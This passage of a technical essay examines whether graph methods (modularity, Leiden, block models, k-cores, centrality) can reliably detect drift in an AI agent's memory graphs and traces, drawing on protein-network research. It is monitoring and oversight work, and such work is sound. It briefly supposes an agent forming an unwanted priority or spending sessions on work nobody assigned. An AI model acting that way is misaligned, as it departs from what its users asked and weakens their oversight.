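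| Text: EucBERT model, average of all token vectors | 71.3 | 74% |
| Text: HyTE-FH model, weighted midpoint of token vectors | 17.0 | 62% |
| Images: original scores | 2.35 | 1.6% |
| Images: scores corrected for hubness | 1.80 | 0.4% |

These results depend partly on the number of queries and items. The text queries filled only 69,800 places, so at least 30% of the passages could not have been retrieved, and random lists would have missed about half. Random lists would also have had a skewness of about 1.2 for the text and 0.2 for the images, and all five systems are well above these values. The systems in the first and third rows share a model architecture but combine token vectors differently, and their skewness differs by a factor of eight. In the image test, the most popular item appeared in 212 lists, compared with about 25 if all images had appeared equally often. The correction only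 reduced this to 182.

In a graph that links each memory to its k nearest neighbours, N is the number of incoming edges, so a memory could become a hub because of where the embedding model happens to place it. Such a memory is often generic. In one of *HypRAG*'s tests, on questions about a television manual, another retrieval model returned the same general passages about picture quality and antennas for every query. A memory like this would also gain joint-retrieval edges to many unrelated memories. The effect may be weaker in an agent's store, which is usually much smaller than these collections and which neither study tested. Such hubs also may not affect the agent's behaviour.

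Nearest-neighbour lists can also hide a small topic. In *The Crowded Embedding Space*, Ashrafi and Roth (2026) started with 50 film noir plots and gradually added plots from related genres such as crime and thrillers. Once they had added about 2,000, fewer than one in five noir plots still had another noir plot as its nearest neighbour, although the noir plots had not changed. The same pattern appeared for newsgroup posts, pairs of duplicate questions and photographs of otters.

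If the assistant spends a month on payments and writes hundreds of notes about them, an older cluster of notes about billing rules might break up in the graph, even though all of those notes are still in the store. This could easily be mistaken for drift. A graph with a fixed similarity threshold would keep the edges between the billing notes.

### Extraction errors, duplicates and deleted memories

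Relation edges depend heavily on the extractor, not on nearest neighbours. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, many errors in systems like HippoRAG now come from entity extraction rather than graph search, though the paper gives no error rate.

Duplicate entities are one example. If the extractor treats "Priya", "Priya S." and "the login maintainer" as three people, each node gets only some of her edges, and a real hub may disappear. The opposite mistake, merging two people called Priya, links unrelated groups. HippoRAG's similarity edges can connect different names for the same thing without merging them. According to *GASim* (2026), the graph version of Mem0, another memory system, merges nodes with similar meanings.

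A few such mistakes can matter a lot because relation graphs are often sparse. The average *REMem* graph for long conversations had fewer relation edges than phrases, so one false edge could join two separate groups. Sparse knowledge graphs also tend to have unstable modules. Errors can spread further when software builds summaries from extracted facts. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* associates this risk with designs centred on facts or summaries. Keeping the original messages takes more storage but lets the analyst check an important edge against its source.

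Maintaining the memories also changes the graph. The basic version of Mem0 lets a language model add, update or delete memories, and deleting a memory also removes its edges. The graph version marks outdated relations as invalid but keeps them. Graphiti stores four timestamps for each edge: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it, and when the system retired it. If a user moved in March and the agent learned of it in May, the graph keeps both dates. This helps an analyst tell a legitimate update from drift, if the extractor got the dates right.

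Deleting memories can make a graph look more coherent than the agent's experience was. *HeLa-Mem* removes a memory if its edges are weak, it has been inactive for a long time and no recent search has returned it. In the example graph, four of the 23 memories were candidates for removal. If those four have few edges, removing them would raise the average number of edges per memory even though the agent's work had not changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends discarding failed tool calls that contain no useful information. This makes sense for retrieval, but repeated failures could be the best evidence of procedural drift, so the analyst would need to look for them in the trace.

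Rewriting a note can change the graph's edges even when no notes are added or removed. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) describes A-MEM, a system that updates existing notes as new information arrives. If the software recalculates an updated note's embedding, the note may have different neighbours. Summarising has a larger effect, because one new node can replace a whole cluster.

Even the groups a memory system maintains itself are a poor baseline for drift. In xMemory, later additions caused 44.91% of existing memories to change group. This regrouping was useful, since the system's average score on questions about long conversations fell from 43.98 to 38.59 when the researchers stopped it from splitting and merging groups. The software also limits each group to 12 memories, so group size partly reflects that setting. Using Graphiti's cluster summaries as nodes would create a related problem,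 because module detection might just recover the clusters Graphiti had already made.

### Checking what survives

Brain researchers also have to choose a threshold when they turn correlations between brain regions into edges. The review *Analyzing complex functional brain networks* (2013) found no agreement on the best threshold, and noted that researchers often repeat an analysis at several. They may set the threshold directly, or choose one that gives a fixed average number of edges per node or a fixed share of all possible edges.

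For agents' memories, keeping the same share of pairs as edges is probably the fairest way to compare embedding models, because a similarity of 0.8 in one model may mean something different in another. An analyst could keep the most similar 2%, 5% and 10% of pairs, repeat this with a second embedding model, and check how often each pair of notes lands in the same module and which notes stay near the top of the hub ranking. In the earlier example of a summary and ten notes, all eleven stay connected at thresholds of both 0.6 and 0.85, but the hub appears only at 0.85.

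Relation graphs need a second extractor, and preferably a repeat run of the first, because a language model may extract different relations from the same text. The analyst can keep the relations that recur and read the source notes for any that hold a group together. The analyst can also remove near duplicates before building any graph, because a cluster of copies will stay connected at almost any threshold.

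A pattern that appears with two embedding models can still be wrong, because both models may share a weakness, such as placing an instruction close to its opposite. Agreement between a similarity graph and a joint-retrieval graph is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the search that retrieved the memories usually relied on similarity too. Agreement with relations extracted from the original messages is better evidence.

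## Finding modules and testing whether they are real

A program can divide any graph into modules, even a random one. It is much harder to tell whether the modules reflect anything about the agent. *Community detection in networks* (Fortunato and Hric, 2016) calls the task "an ill-defined problem" because researchers have not agreed on how to define a community or validate the algorithms. *Community as a Vague Operator* (Schindler and Fuller, 2023) traces the term "community" to a 2002 paper by the physicists Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman, who suggested that dense groups in a social network might share an interest or background. An analyst needs separate evidence that a dense group of an agent's memories has something similar in common.

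### Modularity on six notes

Suppose the debugging assistant has three notes about the login test (A, B and C) and three about billing (D, E and F). Each set of three is fully linked, and a seventh edge joins C to D because both mention the cache. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write the modularity of a division as

Q = Σ [ l_s/L − (d_s/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the modules. L is the number of edges in the graph, l_s is the number inside module s, and d_s is the total degree of the module's nodes. The first term is the share of edges that fall inside the module. The second term is the share we would expect if edges connected nodes at random but every node kept its degree. The graph has 2L edge ends, and d_s of them belong to the module's nodes, so a random edge has both ends in the module with a probability of about (d_s/2L)².

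Each triangle has three internal edges and a total degree of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so

Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (0.429 − 0.25) = 0.357

| Division | Q |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D, E, F | 0.357 |
| A, B and C, D, E, F | 0.122 |
| All six notes together | 0 |
| Each note alone | −0.173 |

A program could score all 203 ways to divide six nodes into modules. The number grows to about 52 trillion for twenty nodes, so for graphs of realistic size, analysts use algorithms that search for a good division without checking every one.

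### The Leiden algorithm

Traag, Waltman and van Eck published the Leiden algorithm in 2019, and GraphRAG uses it to group the entities in its graph. The algorithm can maximize modularity or a similar score, and it works in rounds of three stages each.

In the first stage, every node starts in its own module. The algorithm visits the nodes in random order and moves each one to the neighbouring module that raises the score most, or leaves it in place if no move helps. Suppose it starts with note A. Joining B would add 0.102 to the score and joining C would add 0.082, because C's higher degree makes an edge to it more likely by chance, so A joins B. C then joins A and B, which adds 0.163, compared with 0.051 for joining D. D would lose 0.071 by joining the login notes but gains 0.082 by joining E, and F then joins D and E. Whenever a node moves, the algorithm puts its neighbours in other modules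 back in the queue, since the best module for them may have changed.

The second stage, refinement, checks whether each module should be split into smaller ones. The algorithm separates the module into single nodes and merges them again, but only within that module and only where the parts are well connected. It chooses randomly among the merges that don't lower the score, favouring larger gains. Leiden's predecessor, Louvain, lacks this stage, so it can leave a module in two disconnected pieces if the node that joined them moves to another module.

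In the third stage, each refined group becomes a single node, and the edges between groups become weighted edges. The algorithm then repeats all three stages on this smaller graph and stops when nothing changes. In the example, the two triangles end up as two nodes because merging them would reduce the score from 0.357 to 0.

Because Leiden uses a random order and random merges, two runs on the same graph can return different modules. It also always returns a set of modules, without testing whether the graph supports them.

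### Asking whether the data support any modules

In a stochastic block model, each node belongs to a group, and the chance of an edge between two nodes depends only on their groups. The groups are therefore a possible explanation of the edges. A common version also accounts for each node's degree, so that hubs aren't grouped together just because they have many edges.

An analyst can choose between divisions by description length, the number of bits needed to write down the graph exactly. If the groups help predict the edges, the edges take fewer bits to describe, but describing the groups also takes bits. Peixoto (2021) recommends methods of this kind because they can separate structure from randomness. If no division shortens the description, the best answer is a single group.

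The simplest block model gives these lengths for the six notes:

| What the description has to specify | One group | Two groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the groups | 0 bits | 2.3 bits |
| Which notes are in which group | 0 bits | 4.3 bits |
| Number of edges within and between groups | 0 bits | 5.2 bits |
| The exact edges, given all that | 12.7 bits | 3.2 bits |
| Total | 12.7 bits | 15.0 bits |

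With one group, there are 6,435 ways to place seven edges among the 15 pairs of notes, so specifying the graph takes log₂ 6,435, or 12.7 bits. With two groups, only nine graphs fit, one for each place the connecting edge could go. But describing the groups takes more bits than this saves, so one group gives the shorter description. With four fully linked notes on each side, two groups would give the shorter description, at 19.7 bits compared with 25.2 for one group.

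A division can look obvious and have fairly high modularity even when the graph is too small to be good evidence that the modules are real. This matters for agents because a single run often produces a small graph.

### High modularity without modules

Fortunato and Barthélemy mention a rule of thumb that a modularity above 0.3 or 0.4 clearly indicates modules, though they add that the highest possible score depends on the network. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, show how misleading the rule can be. They studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, and found that the best division scores about

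Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/k)^(2/3)

where S is the number of nodes and k is the average degree. For 1,000 memories with 1,500 random edges, k is 3 and the formula gives 0.71.

The score is high because there are so many ways to divide the graph. One example is a random graph with 200 nodes and an average degree of about four. A typical division into seven modules puts about eight edges inside each. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them usually has about 36 edges inside each module, and a search for the highest score will find it or something close.

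The formula gives a quick check on published figures. Buehler's graph of materials science concepts had a modularity of 0.70. A random graph with the same number of nodes and edges would have a modularity of about 0.45, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. In a graph with three edges per node, 0.70 would be only weak evidence of real modules.

Guimerà and colleagues also calculate the modularity of a line of nodes, each linked only to the next. The best division of S nodes has a modularity of 1 − 2/√S, so a line of 100 nodes has a modularity of 0.8 when cut into ten stretches of ten. A trace graph of execution edges is such a line if the agent never repeats an action. Module detection on a 100-step run would therefore find ten strong modules, each only ten consecutive steps. Under the simple block model, a single group is a better description than these ten modules because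 it takes 696 bits, compared with about 844.

Peixoto shows that maximizing modularity can divide a random graph into 13 communities. He distinguishes descriptive methods, which find a division that scores well on some criterion, from inferential methods, which look for a process that could have produced the network. To choose between them, he asks whether the analyst's conclusions would change if the network turned out to be completely random. They might not if the goal is to give GraphRAG groups of manageable size to summarize. But an analyst who reported that an agent had developed a new preoccupation would have to withdraw the claim, so by this test, drift detection needs an inferential method.

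Inference has limits too, because it only compares explanations that the block model can express. Similarity graphs contain many triangles, since two items that are both similar to a third tend to be similar to each other. A block model may describe these triangles more compactly with groups than without them. The groups would then have strong statistical support but wouldn't show how the agent organizes its work.

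Degree-matched rewiring is a simpler check that works with any algorithm. The analyst randomly rewires the graph while keeping each node's degree, runs the same module detection and compares the scores. The algorithm will almost always find modules in the rewired copy too, so detecting modules doesn't by itself show that they are real. If the real graph scores much higher, its edges are not random given the degrees. A higher score doesn't validate each module, because one tight cluster of duplicate notes could raise it even if the other modules are accidental.

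### Small modules that disappear

Maximizing modularity can also hide real modules by merging them. Merging two modules raises modularity whenever the number of edges between them exceeds d₁d₂/(2L), the number expected by chance, where d₁ and d₂ are the modules' total degrees and L is the number of edges in the graph. In a large graph, this expected number can fall below one, so a single edge between two modules is enough to merge them, however dense each one is inside.

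Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate this with 30 groups of five fully linked nodes, arranged in a ring with one edge between neighbouring groups. Keeping the groups separate gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging them in pairs gives 0.888. In a ring of 20 such groups, keeping them separate would score higher. Adding groups to the ring can therefore cause the original ones to be merged, even though they haven't changed. Similarly, two subjects in a growing memory store could merge into one module only because the agent has written about other things.

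When two equal modules share one edge and each has one edge to the rest of the graph, merging them gives a higher modularity score if each has fewer than √(L/2) internal edges, where L is the number of edges in the whole graph. The average *REMem* graph for long conversations has about 27,000 edges, so the limit is about 116. A fully linked group of 15 nodes has 105 edges, so it could be merged with a neighbouring module. An unwanted priority might well begin as a group of notes smaller than that. With more outside edges, even modules with up to L/4 internal edges can be merged.

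The usual remedy is to multiply the second term of the modularity formula by a resolution parameter, with higher values favouring smaller modules. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, show that low values merge small groups while high values split large ones. When group sizes vary widely, no setting avoids both errors, even if other methods find the groups easily. An assistant with 500 notes on its main project and a dozen on something else would have groups this uneven. The analyst can partly avoid the problem by running module detection again inside each large module, then checking any subdivision against a rewired copy of that module.

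### Many divisions with nearly the same score

*The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) shows that a huge number of other divisions usually score almost as high as the best one. In a graph with k groups of similar size and few edges between them, merging any two groups lowers modularity by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the 20 groups form a chain, an analyst can merge or separate the neighbouring groups at each of the 19 links, which gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible divisions. Larger mergers lower modularity more, but a great many of these divisions still score close to the best. The problem gets worse as a network becomes more modular, because there are more groups to combine.

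High-scoring divisions of the same network can disagree about its largest modules. Good and colleagues found this in the metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. The network has 482 nodes and 1,223 edges. They collected many high-scoring divisions and measured the average distance between them. When they kept each division's nine largest modules and merged the rest, that distance fell by only 0.05%, so almost all the disagreement concerned the large modules, and nearly half concerned the largest two. The average density of the modules varied less across divisions than their sizes did.

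An analyst of an agent's memory can run Leiden a hundred times with different random seeds and count how often each pair of notes ends up in the same module. Pairs that stay together in nearly every run are safer to interpret. This check may be too lenient, because one algorithm tends to find similar divisions each time. In the bacterial network, module density varied less than half as much across Louvain's divisions as across those from a broader search. Good and colleagues consider modularity more reliable for small networks with a few clearly separate modules.

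### The 2026 theorem on sparse knowledge graphs

*Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (Hossain and Sarıyüce, 2026) applies this argument to the graphs that language models extract from text. Such graphs are sparse. In the paper's data sets, the average degree was between 2.88 and 4.42, and 55% to 60% of nodes had only one edge.

Their theorem concerns graphs with a fixed average degree k and a large share of low-degree nodes. Let n_t be the number of nodes with at most t edges. For any tolerance ε above t(2 + k)/2L, the theorem gives

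number of divisions within ε of the best ≥ 2^(n_t/(t + 1))

Suppose a memory graph has 1,000 nodes and 1,500 edges, and 600 of the nodes have at most two edges. Then k is 3, t is 2 and the threshold is 2 × 5/3,000, or about 0.0033. The exponent is 600/3 = 200, so the theorem implies that at least 2²⁰⁰ divisions, roughly 10⁶⁰, have modularity within about 0.0034 of the best.

However, the published proof does not establish this. It identifies 200 low-degree nodes with no edges between them and shows that moving any one of them changes modularity by at most 0.0027. Reaching 2²⁰⁰ divisions requires allowing any combination of the 200 to move, and the changes add up. The resulting tolerance is a constant, about 1.16 in this example, which is more than the difference between a perfect score and zero, so it excludes almost nothing. At a tolerance of 0.0034, the proof guarantees only about 600 divisions,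 each differing from the best by one moved node. Sparse memory graphs may still have an enormous number of near-equal divisions, but the support for that comes from Good and colleagues' argument about weakly linked groups.

In experiments, the divisions also varied less than the theorem would suggest. Hossain and Sarıyüce ran Leiden with ten seeds on graphs of podcasts, news articles and semiconductor companies' earnings calls. The average adjusted Rand index between runs was 0.94, where 1 means identical divisions and 0 means no more agreement than chance. (The paper also reports 2,550 to 2,584 clusters for the podcast graph, which is hard to interpret because it lists only 1,791 nodes.) The effect on retrieval was larger. Of the nodes retrieved under either of two seeds, an average of 73% were retrieved under both. An analyst could therefore see mostly stable modules while the agent that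 relies on them receives noticeably different text.

### What k-cores offer instead

Hossain and Sarıyüce propose replacing Leiden with k-cores. To find the k-core of a graph, a program removes every node with fewer than k edges and repeats this until every remaining node has at least k edges to other remaining nodes. A node's core number is the highest k for which the node is in the k-core. The computation involves no random choices and takes a single pass over the edges.

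They built several versions of GraphRAG on this idea and had five language models compare the answers with those from the Leiden version. With GPT-3.5-turbo writing the answers, the most consistent k-core version won on comprehensiveness in all three collections, 58% to 40% for podcasts, 54% to 38% for news and 54% to 44% for semiconductors. The advantage was small with the stronger GPT-5-mini and partly different documents, where it won 52% to 42% on podcasts, tied at 40% on news, and lost 48% to 50% on Microsoft's earnings calls. The comparison measures how useful the groups are for writing summaries, not whether they are real. Hossain and Sarıyüce found that hierarchical block structures did worse than Leiden at this task, although a block model is the better tool for testing whether a graph has groups at all.

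K-cores do not show which nodes belong together. In the six-note example, every note has at least two edges, and none survives the removal of nodes with fewer than three. All six therefore have core number 2, which puts the login and billing notes in the same core. The method separates groups only if removing nodes disconnects them. The k-core versions of GraphRAG therefore need further rules to split large cores. They base the maximum size on how much text the model can take in, so some of the resulting boundaries will reflect that limit.

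Near-duplicate notes can also produce a high core number. If ten near-identical notes are all linked to each other, each has a core number of at least 9, so the innermost core of a memory graph could consist of duplicates.

A small change in the edges can destroy a k-core, although Hossain and Sarıyüce describe k-cores as robust to such changes. For example, a ring of 100 notes is a 2-core, so each note needs at least two edges to stay in it. Deleting one edge leaves two notes with only one edge each. Those notes drop out, then their neighbors do, until none of the 100 remain. The k-cores of a given graph are the same every time they are computed, which is useful, but this doesn't protect against an extractor that misses an edge.

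### How biologists tested their modules

Biologists face the same difficulty, since nobody has a list of the correct modules in a cell. *Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases* (Choobdar, Ahsen et al., 2019) describes a competition designed to work around this problem. More than 400 participants searched for modules in six networks of human genes and proteins, including networks of protein interactions, signalling and genes that are active together. The organizers removed the gene names and did not identify the networks, so participants could use only the pattern of links. Each module had to contain between 3 and 100 genes, and modules could not overlap.

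The organizers then scored the modules against 180 genetic studies of diseases and other traits. These studies compare the DNA of many people, and their data were completely different from those used to build the networks. A module counted as trait-associated if its genes, taken together, had a significant link to at least one trait. The organizers set the threshold so that about 5% of the modules counted would be false positives. Participants could see their scores on some studies while they worked, but the final ranking used studies that had been held back, which penalized methods tuned to the visible scores.

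The competition assessed 75 methods. The best came from different families of algorithm, performed about equally well and found partly different modules. Most of the trait-associated modules matched core disease pathways, which is good evidence that a network's pattern of links can reveal groups with a shared function. But the score counted the modules that succeeded, not the share that failed, so it doesn't show that a typical module is meaningful. That no method clearly won also fits Good and colleagues' finding that one network can have many good divisions.

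Tests of active-module methods have been less encouraging. These methods combine a network with a measurement for each gene, such as how much its activity changes in a disease, and look for linked genes with large changes. Someone analyzing an agent could do something similar by scoring each memory on how often it came up before failed runs and looking for linked memories with high scores.

Lazareva and colleagues (2021), in *On the limits of active module identification*, ran several of these methods on real protein networks and on random networks in which each protein kept its original number of partners. Except for DOMINO, the methods found modules that were no more biologically meaningful on the real networks than on the random ones. They appeared to learn mainly from how many partners each protein had. Well-studied proteins have more recorded partners and more known links to disease,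 so a method that favours proteins with many partners can return plausible genes without using information about which proteins interact.

DOMINO's developers had run the opposite test, keeping the network and shuffling the measurements among the genes. They found that the biological functions reported for real data often also appeared for shuffled data, according to *A network embedding approach to identify active modules in biological interaction networks* (Pasquier, Guerlais and colleagues, 2023). Those functions came from the network and had nothing to do with the disease. DOMINO tries to avoid this by first dividing the network into densely linked slices, without using the measurements, and then searching for active modules inside each slice.

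Pasquier and colleagues tested their own method, AMINE, against DOMINO and four other methods on 1,000 artificial networks. Each network had 1,000 nodes, about 4,300 edges and one hidden module of ten nodes with unusually strong measurements. DOMINO found the module almost exactly in some networks and missed it completely in others, probably because the module did not always lie within one slice. Two of the other methods, COSINE and DIAMOnD, did worse than picking the ten nodes with the strongest measurements and ignoring the network. AMINE did best, though its median score was only slightly above 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Pasquier and colleagues acknowledge that DOMINO's assumption may hold better in real biological networks.

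Both kinds of shuffling can be applied to agents. If memories linked to failed runs form a module, the analyst can rewire the edges to see whether the degrees alone would produce it, and shuffle the failure scores to see whether random scores would too. A third useful comparison is with the memories that have the highest failure scores, picked without a graph. *GRADE* used a rewiring test on agent traces to see whether exact dependencies help to predict failure.

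### What a module of memories can show

In most memory graphs, edges come mostly from similar wording or from mentions of the same people and things, so passing these checks shows that a module's notes share a topic. The notes may not share a priority, since notes that give opposite instructions could easily be in the same module.

The competition run by Choobdar and colleagues suggests that data not used to build the graph would give stronger evidence that modules are real. For an agent, this could be the tasks its users assigned, the files it opened or the outcomes of its runs. Topic labels that a language model assigns after reading the notes would not qualify, because they come from the same text as the edges.

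Suppose the assistant has 200 notes, 60 of them written during payments tasks, and module detection finds a stable group of 20 notes about payments. A random group of 20 would include about six from payments tasks. If 18 of the 20 come from those tasks, the assigned work explains the module and there is no sign of drift. If only five do, the assistant has been writing about payments during other work, and someone should read the other 15 notes. There may be a harmless explanation, such as a user who kept mentioning an unpaid invoice.

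*The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) gives two formal methods for comparing labels with network structure. One fits a block model using the real labels as groups, then refits it with the labels shuffled among the nodes. If the real labels fit much better, they are related to the network's structure. The paper also warns against treating such labels as the correct answer, which exists only for artificial networks built with known groups. An agent's notes might divide by project, user and type of error all at once, so modules that match the project labels poorly could still be real.

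Traces can give stronger evidence than labels that a module is real. If the agent retrieves the payments notes during unrelated tasks and then opens payment files that those tasks don't require, the module corresponds to something the agent does. The notes might still be a by-product of the behaviour rather than its cause, and the analyst would have to remove them and rerun the agent to find out.

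## Ranking nodes by centrality

Rerunning an agent without one of its memories is slow, so an analyst who has thousands to test must choose which to remove first. Centrality could guide that choice if the highest-ranking memories or steps also have the most influence on what the agent does. Biologists have been testing the equivalent claim about proteins since 2001, and the correlation they started with has held up better than their explanation for it.

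### Three measures and the flow each assumes

The simplest measure is degree. If A_uv is 1 when nodes u and v share an edge and 0 when they don't, the degree of v is

k(v) = Σ_u A_uv

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others:

B(v) = Σ σ_st(v) / σ_st

The sum runs over every pair of nodes s and t other than v. Here σ_st is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σ_st(v) is the number of those paths that pass through v.

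Take the two triangles of notes again, with A, B and C about the login test, D, E and F about billing, and one edge from C to D. The shortest path from A or B to any of the billing notes goes through C. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs, so C has a betweenness of 6, and by symmetry so does D. The other four notes lie on no shortest path between two others and score 0. (Bockholt and Zweig (2021), in *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by empirical flow data*, count each pair in both directions, which would double these scores.)

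PageRank, which Google developed for web pages, imagines a walker that follows edges at random and sometimes jumps somewhere else. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory*, use a version equivalent to

PR(v) = α r(v) + (1 − α) Σ_u PR(u) w_uv / w_u

where α is the chance of a jump at each step, r(v) is the chance that a jump lands on v, w_uv is the weight of the edge between u and v, and w_u is the total weight of u's edges. In ordinary PageRank, a jump is equally likely to land on any node. In personalized PageRank, it lands only on chosen nodes, such as the people and things a query mentions.

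With α set to 0.15, the six notes score as follows:

| Notes | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 3 | 6 | 0.208 |
| A, B, E and F | 2 | 0 | 0.146 |

Each note's PageRank score is close to its share of the total degree, which is 0.214 for C and D and 0.143 for the others. When edges have no direction, PageRank often provides little information beyond degree.

Borgatti (2005) argues in *Centrality and Network Flow* that centrality measures rest on unstated assumptions about how something travels through the network. Bockholt and Zweig explain that betweenness assumes an indivisible item, like a parcel, takes a shortest path, and that every pair of nodes exchanges the same amount of traffic. PageRank assumes that whatever is travelling moves at random and can return to the same node. Degree reflects only what passes directly between neighbours.

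A search can return a billing note without going through the cache note that links it to the login notes, and the model can read the billing and login notes at once. C's score of 6 therefore doesn't mean that the agent passes through C when it changes subject. By contrast, HippoRAG2, a later version of HippoRAG, uses personalized PageRank to select what the agent reads, so those scores do affect the agent. But it computes them separately for each query, and a single ranking of the whole store would not reproduce them.

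Betweenness is also awkward for traces. A run with no repeated actions forms a line, in which step i of n has a betweenness of (i − 1)(n − i). The six steps of the flight booking score 0, 4, 6, 6, 4 and 0. Reading the baggage rules and holding the seat score highest only because they came in the middle.

Even a process that seems to suit betweenness may not follow the shortest paths that the measure assumes. Bockholt and Zweig used records of a game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. Five players went from "Train" to "Apple", which takes at least three clicks. None found a shortest path, and all five went through "Food", which is on none of the shortest paths. Across four sets of real flows, replacing the measure's assumptions with actual behaviour usually changed the overall ranking little, but individual nodes moved a lot, including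 some near the top. This is a problem for drift detection, which would usually concern a few particular nodes. *A measure of betweenness centrality* proposes a version based on random walks, which gives some credit to longer routes.

### Why yeast's hub proteins tend to be essential

Biology's best-known claim about centrality comes from *Lethality and centrality in protein networks* by Jeong, Mason and colleagues (2001). They mapped 2,240 physical interactions among 1,870 yeast proteins and compared each protein's degree with the effect of deleting its gene. A protein is essential if the cell cannot survive or reproduce without it. About 21% of the proteins with five or fewer links were essential, compared with about 62% of those with more than 15. However, the second group contained only about a dozen proteins, or about 0.7% of those whose deletion had a known effect.

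Jeong and colleagues suggested that hubs are essential because they hold the network together. When they removed the hubs in a computer model, the paths between the remaining proteins quickly became longer, while removing random proteins made little difference. Biologists later called the link between degree and essentiality the centrality-lethality rule.

One objection was that biologists study essential proteins more and so discover more of their partners. *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential* (Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues, 2008) compared six yeast networks, partly to address this possible bias. Hubs were more often essential in all six, but the relationship was weak in the network built from a two-hybrid screen, which systematically tests pairs of proteins for direct contact. *Protein-protein Interaction Networks of E. coli and S. cerevisiae are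 similar* reports that in both organisms, essentiality rose with degree in interactions collected from the literature and in data on shared protein complexes, but not in two-hybrid data.

Study bias probably explains some but not all of the rule. Jeong and colleagues' data came mostly from two-hybrid screens, and one of the networks with a clear relationship came entirely from systematic experiments. However, an edge in that network means two proteins belong to the same complex, so a protein's degree partly measures the size of its complex.

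He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, proposed that a few interactions are themselves essential, so that a cell needs both partners. A protein with more interactions is more likely to have at least one of these. This explanation doesn't depend on hubs holding the network together.

To estimate how many interactions are essential, they counted those that join two essential proteins. Their network of 4,126 proteins and 7,356 interactions had 807. They then rewired it 10,000 times while keeping every protein's degree, and found an average of 592.6. Attributing the whole excess to essential interactions gives

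α = (807 − 592.6) / 7,356 = 2.9%

(This α is unrelated to the one in PageRank.) They also estimated that any protein has a chance β of about 12.6% of being essential for some other reason. The chance that a protein with k interactions is essential is then

P(k) = 1 − (1 − α)^k (1 − β)

or about 15% for one interaction and 35% for ten. This matched the data well for proteins with up to ten interactions. As a check on β, 11.9% of the proteins with no recorded interactions were essential. Once He and Zhang accounted for degree, essential proteins did not have higher betweenness than other proteins.

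Zotenko and colleagues rejected both explanations. If hubs were essential because they connect the network, removing essential proteins should break it up more than removing other proteins with the same degrees. In most of the six networks, the difference was small or absent. Betweenness also predicted essentiality less well than degree did in five of the six networks, and it was not significantly related to essentiality once they controlled for degree. *Essentiality and centrality in protein interaction networks revisited* likewise found only slightly more essential proteins than expected among high-betweenness proteins in *E. coli*, yeast and humans.

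He and Zhang's explanation failed a different test. It implies that if two proteins don't interact, whether one is essential doesn't depend on whether the other is. Zotenko and colleagues looked at 1,849 non-interacting pairs in one network, all with at least three partners in common. Both proteins were essential or both were non-essential in 1,135 pairs, compared with about 945 predicted by He and Zhang's explanation.

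Their own explanation is that essentiality is a property of groups of proteins. Some densely linked groups do a job the cell can't do without, and proteins in these groups have many links because the groups are dense. Hubs in these groups were essential 76% to 85% of the time, depending on the network. Other hubs were essential only 13% to 35% of the time, which is close to the average for all proteins. The comparison is partly circular, because they chose groups that contained many essential proteins. But when they assigned essentiality at random to proteins of the same degrees and repeated the selection, the hubs outside the groups were essential more often than in the real data, at 25% to 51%. *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules* (Song and Singh, 2013) also treats essentiality as a property of modules, after separating the links within complexes and processes from those between them.

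Degree therefore correlates with essentiality in most kinds of data, but the evidence does not support the idea that a protein matters because it connects distant parts of the network. For agents, this suggests trying degree before more elaborate centrality measures. It also suggests that a hub note may matter because of the group it belongs to. If several notes describe the same payment procedure, removing the best-connected one may have no effect, while removing all of them stops the agent from paying.

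### A settings file at the top of every ranking

Suppose the debugging assistant has worked for twenty sessions. Each one starts by reading the same settings file and continues with three actions that occur in no other session. If the analyst merges the sessions into one graph and ignores the direction of the edges, the graph has 61 nodes and these scores:

| Measure | Settings file | Highest score of any other node |
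|---|---|---|
| Degree | 20 | 2 |
| Betweenness | 1,710 | 116 |
| PageRank | 0.136 | 0.018 |

The file has a betweenness of 1,710 because there are 190 pairs of sessions, and each pair gives nine pairs of actions connected only through the file.

None of these scores depends on what the other sixty actions were, so they would be the same whether the assistant did only its assigned repairs or spent half the sessions on something nobody had asked for. The assistant may not have chosen to read the file, since developers can program the surrounding software to load it automatically. Removing the file might make every session fail, so it could be essential in the biologists' sense without showing what the agent favours.

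The ranking also depends on how edge direction is treated. If paths must follow the arrows, no other node leads to the file, so its betweenness falls to 0 and its PageRank is the lowest in the graph. If the log also links the end of each session to the start of the next, the file ranks first again.

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, has a general forum that causes much the same problem as the settings file. In one of *Let There Be Claws*'s graphs, two agents share an edge if they have posted in the same forum. About 32 million of the 52 million possible pairs were linked, largely because of the general forum. The study reduced the problem by weighting each shared forum by 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of agents who posted there, so sharing a forum of five counts for far more than sharing a forum of 5,000. An analyst could similarly give less weight to actions that occur in more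 sessions, or drop those that occur in nearly every session.

The Moltbook rankings were still hard to interpret after the correction. The ten agents with the highest degree scored within 2% of one another, so their order means very little. Only four of them were also among the ten with the highest betweenness.

### Old entries and retrieval that feeds on itself

A memory can also become a hub just by being old. Suppose each new note links to three existing notes chosen at random. Once the store holds 1,000 notes, the tenth note has about 17 edges on average, the 500th has about five and the newest has three. The early notes lead the ranking although nothing about their content attracted links. On Moltbook, accounts that joined early had more upvotes, before any correction for account age. It is fairer to compare a note with others of the same age, or to count only the links it gained in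 the past month.

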